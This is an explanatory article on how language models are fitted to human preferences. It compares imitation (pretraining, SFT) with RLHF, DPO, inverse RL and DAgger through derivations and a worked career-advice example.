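# Imitation and human feedback as ways of fitting language model replies to what people want

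## How language models are trained on human text and on human feedback

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing writing. The trained model can continue almost any document but works poorly as an assistant, so they train it further in two main ways. They can show it good replies and train it to reproduce them. They can also have it write replies, ask people which are better, and adjust it to write more like the preferred ones.

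Training a language model to copy human replies is simpler than training it on human judgments, which usually means training several models and generating a lot of text along the way. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, gave three reasons to doubt that copying is enough. Training to copy makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. It pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the collection along with the good ones. And a model trained only to continue human-written text must continue its own text once in use, where the quality can slip.

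Developers cannot write down what users want and train for that. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give humour as an example, since people recognise a funny reply but nobody has a formula for one. Developers can instead collect funny replies and train the model to imitate them, or infer from people's reactions what they find funny and train the model toward that. There are reasons to expect imitation to fall short, but they do not establish by how much, and a large and careful enough collection of replies might close most of the gap.

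### One prompt through the stages

The standard training method dates from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes, as an example prompt, a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. That request can illustrate each stage of training.

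Pretraining uses text largely from the web, which people wrote for their own purposes, and nobody judges what the model writes. The training program gives the model a passage up to some point, then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token the author actually wrote next. Developers call this self-supervised because the correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to add labels. Pretraining corrects only poor predictions of the next token. If the career request appeared on a page of writing exercises, the best prediction of what follows might well be another exercise.

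Nathan Lambert gives an example in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained Meta model with no further training, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with a governor, a senator, some dated news items and a remark about the calendar for 2009. This text could plausibly appear on a web page, but it is a muddled answer.

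The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses text that people write specifically for the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write demonstrations, which are replies for the model to reproduce. For the career request, a contractor would write five decent ideas. The contractors also wrote most of the roughly 13,000 training prompts used in this stage, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions and OpenAI needed some to start from. The rest came from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website.

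Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works much like pretraining. Lambert explains in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter that both stages use the same loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For SFT, developers change the data and mask the prompt, so that the model trains on predicting only the reply. They also take smaller steps, with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower. SFT corrects the model for giving low probability to each token of a contractor's reply, just as pretraining did with text from web pages. It doesn't evaluate the replies the model would have written itself.

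Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are both imitation in the broad sense. The model first learns to imitate whoever wrote the corpus, then people chosen to do the job it is meant to do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system reproduces an expert's actions without a reward signal.

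SFT still involves some judgment in practice. Someone selects the demonstrators, and Ouyang and colleagues used scores from a model of human preferences to choose which version of their SFT model to keep. The demonstrations also now often come from other models instead of people. Lambert recalls that human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but says that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. If the model that wrote the demonstrations had gone through feedback training, a model trained only to imitate them may still pick up some of the effects of that training.

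After SFT, the model itself writes several different lists in response to the career request, and a contractor ranks between four and nine of them. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractor only needs to be able to tell a better list from a worse one, not to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

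The contractors were not the users, so OpenAI asked them to infer what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors can infer this wrongly. Someone asking for career ideas might be bored or close to burning out, and the contractor has only one line of text to judge from. Collecting the rankings does not by itself change the model.

The last stage of training needs far more judgments than 40 people could give, so developers next use the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. OpenAI built its reward model from an SFT model with the last layer removed and trained it on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Training corrects the reward model when it doesn't score the preferred reply far enough above the rejected one. The difference between two scores represents the odds that a person would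 pick one reply over the other. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

In that last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model starts from its SFT version and receives prompts with no human reply attached. If it writes a list of career ideas, for example, the reward model scores the whole list at once. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens of that list more probable if the score was higher than expected, and less probable if it was lower. If lists with concrete steps score higher than lists of platitudes, the model will write more concrete steps over many rounds. Contractors neither write these replies nor read them during this stage, and the reward model's scores stand in for their judgements.

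To limit how far reinforcement learning changes the model, the developers subtract a penalty from each score. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of its SFT version, and it estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single type of reply and to keep its replies similar to those the reward model saw in training. The scores are less reliable for unfamiliar text, and pushing too hard against them leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. OpenAI further constrained the final InstructGPT models by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so the models kept learning to imitate existing text during feedback training.

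Training a reward model on comparisons and then using it for reinforcement learning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

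### Using preferences and using the model's own samples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate replies written by someone else, while in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns from judgments of its own replies. If a model improves after moving from SFT to RLHF, the cause could be the use of judgments, the use of its own text, or both.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, and the adjustment is larger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. Under certain assumptions the goal is the same as in RLHF. But the pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, and the model writes no replies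 during training. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, describe such methods as ones that draw no fresh samples from the model being trained.

In the textbook version, the SFT model writes both replies in each pair and people choose between them, so the data resemble what the model would write when training begins. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, whose replies may come from other models. In both cases, the data stay fixed while the model changes during training. If the model starts opening every list of career ideas with the same pep talk, and no pair in the dataset contains that pep talk, the training includes no human judgment of it.

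This difference is described as on-policy versus off-policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a system's way of acting. On-policy data are replies sampled from the current version of the model during training. All other data are off-policy, including replies that the same model wrote last month. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, on this distinction. They separate it from offline versus online, which usually concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing.

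The literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline RLHF" when all the human preferences are collected beforehand, and "online RLHF" when developers gather more as they go. Stiennon and colleagues called their data collection offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained between batches, yet their PPO stage sampled new summaries throughout. A training run can therefore use on-policy samples with human judgments collected offline.

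The table separates whether a method uses preferences from whether it uses fresh samples. It includes two later methods related to the original recipe. Online preference optimisation still uses pairwise comparisons, but it compares new replies sampled from the current model. On-policy distillation trains a model on text it has written itself, with a stronger model supplying the targets.

| Method | Uses preferences between replies? | Uses the model's own fresh samples? |
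|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No, existing text | No |
| SFT | No, demonstrations | No |
| DPO in its usual form | Yes | No, a fixed set of pairs |
| Online preference optimisation | Yes | Yes, or nearly fresh ones |
| RLHF | Yes, through a reward model | Yes |
| RLVR | No, automatic checks | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | No, a stronger model's targets | Yes |

Closed-loop feedback is training in which something judges the model's own outputs and the judgments change what it writes later. Pretraining and SFT are open-loop, since nothing the model writes affects its training. RLHF has a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to update the language model, repeatedly and without human involvement. In the slow loop, people compare replies from the updated model so that developers can retrain the reward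 model. OpenAI could have repeated the slow loop indefinitely, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of replies from SFT models, and only some were of replies from models already trained with PPO. DPO completes the loop once if it uses pairs of replies from the model's own SFT version, but it is open-loop if it uses a public dataset of other models' replies.

### Three meanings of "miscalibrated to users"

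The claim that imitation leaves a model miscalibrated to its users could mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In statistics, confidence calibration means agreement between how sure a model is and how often it is right, regardless of what users like. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are correct. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, or ask the model to state a figure.

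Preference fit is how often people prefer a model's replies to those of a baseline. The measure is meaningless unless both the baseline and the people are specified. For InstructGPT, the people were mostly contractors reading prompts written by strangers. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, largely their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

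Population match is how closely the spread of a model's answers follows the spread of answers in some group. If 30 percent of a country's adults favour a policy, a model that matches them well will favour it in 30 percent of its samples. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a model "well-calibrated" to the population, and this term causes much of the confusion between population match and confidence. Population match is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a community. It is less suitable for products that need tight control over what the model says, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Few researchers have tried to train for it directly. Sorensen and colleagues knew of no procedure in 2024, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports only a few attempts,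 though plenty of work measures the mismatch.

A model can imitate people accurately without being helpful or well calibrated. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that asserts it in half of its replies matches the population perfectly but is close to useless to anyone who wants the right answer. If the model states every reply as certain, it is badly overconfident. If it attaches 50 percent confidence to each reply, and does the same on other questions where it is right half the time, it is well calibrated but no more helpful. A model that always gives the correct answer would please the person asking but would no longer resemble the population. If the people who compare replies hold the misconception themselves, they may prefer a confident wrong answer, so preference fit can improve while confidence calibration gets worse.

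## Theory: what each training objective asks the model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have different objectives, and we can derive which model would do best on each. The results hold for an ideal model with unlimited data and capacity, so real training only approaches them, but they show the direction in which each method moves a model.

Human replies to the request for ideas about regaining enthusiasm for one's career might be 50 percent evasive, 30 percent partly useful and 20 percent direct. These figures are invented, but they are enough to compare the methods.

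### Imitation and log loss

For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the SFT loss is

−log π(y | x) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Here π is the model, π(y | x) is the probability it gives to the whole reply, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the reply's tokens. Training averages this loss over all the demonstrations. With natural logarithms, a token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and adds 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5. The amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

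Suppose a share p(k) of human replies is of kind k and the model gives that kind probability π(k), so that the average loss is −Σ p(k) log π(k). This loss is lowest when the model matches the human proportions exactly. Moving a small amount of probability from kind a to kind b raises the loss by p(a)/π(a) and lowers it by p(b)/π(b), per unit moved. If the two ratios differ, moving probability toward the kind with the higher ratio lowers the loss. At the minimum, the ratio must therefore be the same for every kind, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that ratio is 1.

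In the career example, the 50/30/20 model has a loss of 1.03, which is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the human replies. No model can have a lower loss, and any loss above that is the KL divergence KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(k) log(p(k)/π(k)). A model that gave 18 percent evasive, 29 percent partly useful and 53 percent direct replies would have a loss of 1.36, though most people would prefer it to the 50/30/20 model. A model that was always direct would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to replies that people did write.

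A perfect imitator is therefore calibrated to what writers write. The 50 percent probability it gives to evasive replies accurately predicts what the next contractor will write, but it doesn't measure whether the user wants an evasive reply. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its likelier replies, would make things worse here because the likeliest reply is evasive.

### From comparisons to a reward

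The reward model usually turns people's comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The reward r(x, a) is the score of reply a to prompt x, and the logistic function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of choice. A person perceives each reply's reward with some random error and picks the reply that seems better. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side.

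Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected comparisons. This is log loss again, so the reward model is also trained to imitate people, but it imitates their choices between replies instead of their writing.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if evasive, partly useful and direct replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, people prefer a partly useful reply to an evasive one 73 percent of the time, and a direct reply to a partly useful one equally often. Those two rates imply that people prefer a direct reply to an evasive one 88 percent of the time. If labellers did so only 75 percent of the time, no three rewards could fit all three rates. A single reward per reply also cannot distinguish evenly split labellers from indifferent ones, since both give a reward difference of zero. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement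 Learning*, doubts that real preference data often satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, think the assumption is unreasonable for judgments pooled across raters, though they use it for most of their analysis.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

In its standard form, RLHF tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

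E is an average over training prompts x and over replies y that the model itself writes. The reference model π₀ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the dots stand for all possible replies. The KL term is Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The positive number β is the amount of extra reward needed to offset each unit of divergence.

The best possible model has a simple formula. For one prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is a single sum:

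Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Define a new distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, so that q adds up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the sum cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so the optimum is where the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. This gives π = q, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

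Rafailov and colleagues used the same rearrangement in direct preference optimisation (DPO) to avoid training a separate reward model. The rearrangement expresses a reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it, and subtracting the rewards of two replies to the same prompt cancels the β log Z term. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, DPO and RLHF produce the same model.

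At β = 1, the three kinds of reply in the career example get multipliers of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each result by the total gives the proportions in the table. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

| Training | Evasive | Partly useful | Direct | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 |
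| RLHF, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 |

At β = 1, the 18/29/53 mix scores higher than either always being direct or staying at the reference. A model that was always direct would earn a reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. Staying at the reference scores 0.70, and the mix scores 1.03.

The rise in mean reward is unsurprising, because RLHF maximises reward and imitation does not. A developer could also delete the evasive demonstrations and run SFT on the rest. The model would then give partly useful replies 60 percent of the time and direct replies 40 percent of the time, for a mean reward of 1.40, slightly above RLHF at β = 1. Imitation can therefore do well on this measure if people have already judged which replies belong in the data. RLHF depends on the rewards being right. If the raters had preferred evasive replies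 and produced rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the same formula would give a model that is evasive 78 percent of the time.

The formula also limits what feedback can add. A reply that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. A reply that it writes once in a million times needs a reward advantage of about 14β before it becomes common.

### Feedback as Bayesian updating

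*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the reweighted distribution q is the posterior.

In the career example, subtracting 2 from every reward changes only Z, so we can use rewards of −2, −1 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Suppose an editor keeps each evasive human reply with probability 14 percent, each partly useful one with probability 37 percent, and every direct one. The remaining replies are 18 percent evasive, 29 percent partly useful and 53 percent direct, which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. Halving β has the same effect as making every reply pass this selection twice.

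On this reading, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They regard this as a defect, though they concede that for translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output. Even then, they argue, a full distribution carries useful information about the model's uncertainty. How much the loss of variety matters depends on the request. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water needs one answer, but a thousand people who ask for career ideas may be worse off if they all get the same five.

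Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the success of RLHF to minimising a divergence rather than to maximising a reward. Their main evidence is that reward maximisation alone degrades a model's text, while a method called Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning. But the reward still defines the target. If every reply earned the same reward, the posterior would equal the prior, and RLHF would leave the SFT model unchanged. The analogy with Bayes' rule is also imperfect, because developers choose β, which sets the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

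### How each method changes the model

Training moves a model in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters improves the objective fastest. Jiang and colleagues set the two gradients side by side. Written as directions of improvement, they are

SFT: the average over demonstrations of ∇ log π(y | x)

Reinforcement learning: the average over the model's own replies of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

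Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both use ∇ log π(y | x), the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes reply y to prompt x more probable. SFT weights every demonstration equally, while reinforcement learning weights each reply by its reward. Developers usually subtract the average reward first, which leaves the average direction unchanged.

When a model's replies are already 50 percent evasive, 30 percent partly useful and 20 percent direct, they match the mix in the demonstrations, so the SFT updates cancel out. Reinforcement learning still changes the model. The average reward is 0.70, so a direct reply scores 1.3 above average, and multiplying that by its 20 percent frequency gives a net push of +0.26. The net push is +0.09 for partly useful replies and −0.35 for evasive ones. The KL penalty has no effect at first because the model still equals its reference.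 It pulls the model back as it moves away, and at β = 1 the reward and the penalty balance at 18 percent evasive, 29 percent partly useful and 53 percent direct.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes. If the model gave a direct reply once in a million samples, a training run might never produce one to reward, whereas training on a single demonstration would immediately make direct replies more likely. This is one reason to run SFT first.

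### Rewriting imitation as reinforcement learning

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT gradient can be written as a reinforcement learning gradient. In this version, the model samples replies, and each reply gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise. The reward is then divided by the model's probability of producing that reply. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand samples, that one reward is multiplied by a thousand, so the two factors cancel and the average result is the ordinary SFT gradient.

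When SFT is rewritten as reinforcement learning, a reply that differs from the demonstration by one harmless word gets zero reward, the same as gibberish. *GFT* (2026) therefore treats SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, with extremely sparse reward and high variance. However, the high variance comes from the hypothetical sampling in this formulation, while actual SFT trains directly on the demonstration and samples no replies.

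The identity shows only that the two methods have the same gradient when the weights are held fixed. This is too weak to support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that training with both methods ultimately collapses to the reinforcement learning objective. The identity holds for any demonstration, however bad, so it cannot show that SFT contains information about which replies people prefer. SFT is also not maximising a real reward. The average of "1 for a match, divided by the model's probability" equals 1 for every model that could write the demonstration, so no such model scores higher than any other. Wu and colleagues say their characterisation serves "solely as a theoretical lens".

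The lens did lead to a useful experiment. Dividing by the model's probability gives great weight to demonstrations that are unlikely under the model, so Wu and colleagues cancelled that factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 31.6 after the modified version. However, mathematics has right answers, and the modification favours whatever the model already tends to write. In the career example, if each kind of reply is treated as a single choice, the modification would push the 50/30/20 model toward evasive replies.

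Swamy and colleagues, however, examined a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred reply and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. They found that the variant's linear form has the same average gradient as SFT, because pushing down the probability of all the model's own samples equally has no net effect. Using the model's own text therefore changes the goal of training only if something judges some of that text better than the rest.

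### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. For a target p and a model π, forward KL is KL(p ‖ π), which averages over the target. Reverse KL is KL(π ‖ p), which averages over the model. SFT minimises forward KL, with human text as the target. RLHF minimises the reverse KL(π ‖ q), as the derivation of its optimum showed. Zeng and colleagues call the RLHF penalty "forward", but the usage here is more common.

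Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes. *TMPO* (2026) explains that forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the target approaches zero. Reverse KL adds nothing for a reply the model never writes, however common it is in the target, but it heavily penalises the model for writing replies the target almost never contains. Forward KL therefore favours a model that covers the whole target, while reverse KL favours one that covers part of it well.

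Suppose a good reply is either formal or chatty. The target distribution puts 49 percent on each style and splits the remaining 2 percent between two awkward blends. A limited model can either give all four equal shares or write formally 97 percent of the time and use each of the others 1 percent of the time. The even spread has the lower forward KL (0.60 against 1.57), but the mostly formal model has the lower reverse KL (0.62 against 1.27). The even spread produces an awkward blend half the time, while the mostly formal model almost never produces a chatty reply.

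Each method uses the direction it does for a practical reason. Forward KL needs samples from the target. For imitation, people have already written those samples, but nobody has a stock of replies drawn from the reweighted distribution q. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the obstacle to using forward KL in reinforcement learning.

The direction matters only when a model cannot reach its target or stops before it gets there. A model flexible enough to match q exactly would end at q with either direction. In the career example, any change in variety comes from the reward. One measure of variety is the number of equally likely kinds of reply that would be as unpredictable as the actual mix. It is 2.8 for imitation, 2.7 for RLHF at β = 1 and 1.8 at β = 0.5. A moderate reweighting changes which replies are common but barely reduces variety, while a strong one reduces it a lot.

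Researchers disagree about why variety collapses in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reverse KL structure of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes. Reward minus penalty is the same as reverse KL to q, apart from a constant and the factor β, so the two explanations largely divide the same formula in different ways.

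Experiments that reverse the direction of the KL penalty toward the reference model give mixed results. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model trained with a reverse KL penalty produced one style of solution, while one trained with a forward KL penalty produced several and was more accurate, both on a single attempt and over many. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning on a small Qwen model, probably because the forward penalty kept the output more random than was useful. Both experiments used automatically checked answers, so they are better evidence of how variety affects problem-solving than of what users like.

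### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning combines elements of imitation and RLHF. Like SFT, it starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer a reward and then trains the model on its own samples to increase that reward. Zeng and colleagues describe a version that searches for the reward whose optimal model makes the demonstrations most probable. In practice, the procedure often alternates between raising the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's current replies and training the model on the new reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) classes RLHF itself as inverse reinforcement learning because it too infers a reward from a fixed dataset before training the model against it.

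Inferring a reward does not by itself solve the problem with imitation. Suppose the reference model gives the three kinds of career reply equal shares and β = 1. To reproduce the 50/30/20 split, the inferred reward must be 0.92 higher for evasive replies than for direct ones. The method assumes that people do what they value, so it treats a common habit as a preference. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, SFT on tokens is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning.

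Any advantage over SFT must then come from restricting the reward, or from how well the reward generalizes to new replies. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward severely. Its method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the share of the text on each of several topics. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's replies using those numbers and their combinations, and replies that more closely resemble demonstrations get a higher reward. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations were written by GPT-5.1 rather than humans, with separate replies for adults and for children.

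With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct won 79.0 percent of decided comparisons against the original model. PARED alone won 72.1 percent, and PARED after SFT won 85.8 percent. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than SFT alone, winning 64.6 percent compared with 57.9 percent. The judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these figures measure fit to human preferences only indirectly.

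The reward depended on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, Gemma 3 27B, as well as on the demonstrations. To test how much those scores could explain, Wiliński and colleagues trained the SFT model to maximise them directly. Its win rate fell to 73.8 percent, below that of SFT alone. The demonstrations had evidently supplied information missing from the scores about how much of each quality a good reply to that audience should have.

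## Theory: what demonstrations leave out

An ideal imitator would give each reply as often as its demonstrators would. A real model, trained on a finite set of demonstrations, makes mistakes of its own, and the demonstrations give it little guidance on how to continue after one. A contractor's demonstration can also rest on facts that appear nowhere in the prompt, and learning to write such replies doesn't teach the model those facts.

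### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model only continues text that people wrote, but in use it must continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a model starts a list of five career ideas but drifts into an anecdote during the second, it must continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations. The next token is then more likely to be a bad one, which makes the text even less like the demonstrations.

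The standard analysis comes from work on programs that learned to play a racing game and a Mario game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

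cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is how often the learner departs from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. One factor of T arises because the learner can go wrong at any step, so the probability of departing from the expert at some point is at most Tε. The other arises because training covered none of the situations that follow a departure, so all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may go badly.

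Suppose a model writes a bad token 0.1 percent of the time when everything before it is sound, and a reply is 100 tokens long. If the model recovers at once, it will write 0.1 bad tokens per reply on average. If one bad token makes every later token bad, the average is 4.9. (The chance that token t is bad is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and adding this up over 100 tokens gives 4.9.) The bound allows 10. About 90 percent of the replies without recovery still contain no bad tokens, but the rest contain 51 on average. At 1,000 tokens, the average number of bad tokens per reply is 1 with immediate recovery and 368 without recovery.

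The quadratic growth is a worst case, but some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. Its formula gives 4.7 mistakes for the same error rate and length. The formula fits a program that copies a yes-or-no symbol along a sequence, where one copying error reverses every later symbol until a second error reverses them back.

### Having the expert correct the learner

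Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As in ordinary imitation, the learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labels to the data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Early versions of the learner make mistakes that lead to situations no later version will meet, so the expert can choose some of the actions in the first rounds.

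After enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies a different bound:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε′ + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε′ is the error rate of the best single learner in hindsight, measured on the situations that the learners themselves reached. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to length. With u = 10 and the same error rate and length as before, the middle term comes to one bad token. But ε′ may well be higher than ε, because the situations a learner reaches through its own mistakes can be harder to handle. And if a wrong action can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again.

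For a language model, DAgger would mean showing a contractor the first half of the model's own list, including the anecdote, and asking what should come next. Collecting such corrections at every point of every reply would be very slow. On-policy distillation works the same way but uses a stronger model instead of a contractor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains the model on text it has written, but a score for the whole reply doesn't identify the token that went wrong or supply a better one.

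### When plain imitation avoids the problem

The quadratic bound motivated a long line of methods like DAgger, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too pessimistic about the way developers train language models. The older analysis has the learner minimise the number of steps on which it disagrees with the expert. Language models instead minimise log loss over the whole demonstration. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

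shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is the expert's average reward minus the learner's. In the formula, R is the largest total reward a reply can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate models training chooses among. The formula does not include the length of the reply.

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a reply. They have written the same text up to their first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing. The proof therefore doesn't depend on what the learner does with text unlike the demonstrations. It counts the whole reply as lost once the two disagree, a loss of at most R. With log loss training, the chance of a disagreement falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the demonstrations are.

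This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error rate per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, so the error rate per token can fall as length grows. In the earlier example, if replies were ten times as long, the error rate would fall from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. A model that never recovers from an error would then write about 48 bad tokens in 1,000, nearly the same share as 4.9 in 100.

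The result requires that the set of candidate models include one that matches the expert and not become more complex as replies get longer. The second condition is plausible for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they use the same parameters at every position. Variation in the expert's replies is a bigger difficulty, since contractors asked for career ideas will not all write the same list. When the expert varies, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If reward also builds up token by token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and Foster and colleagues prove that corrections from the expert cannot remove this growth in general. But if a user gives the reply a single rating, R stays fixed and the number needed still does not depend on length.

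If no candidate model can match the expert, length may matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues tested their theory with imitators of the same design as the experts, so an exact match was always possible. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall. On a text task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute the growth to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings.

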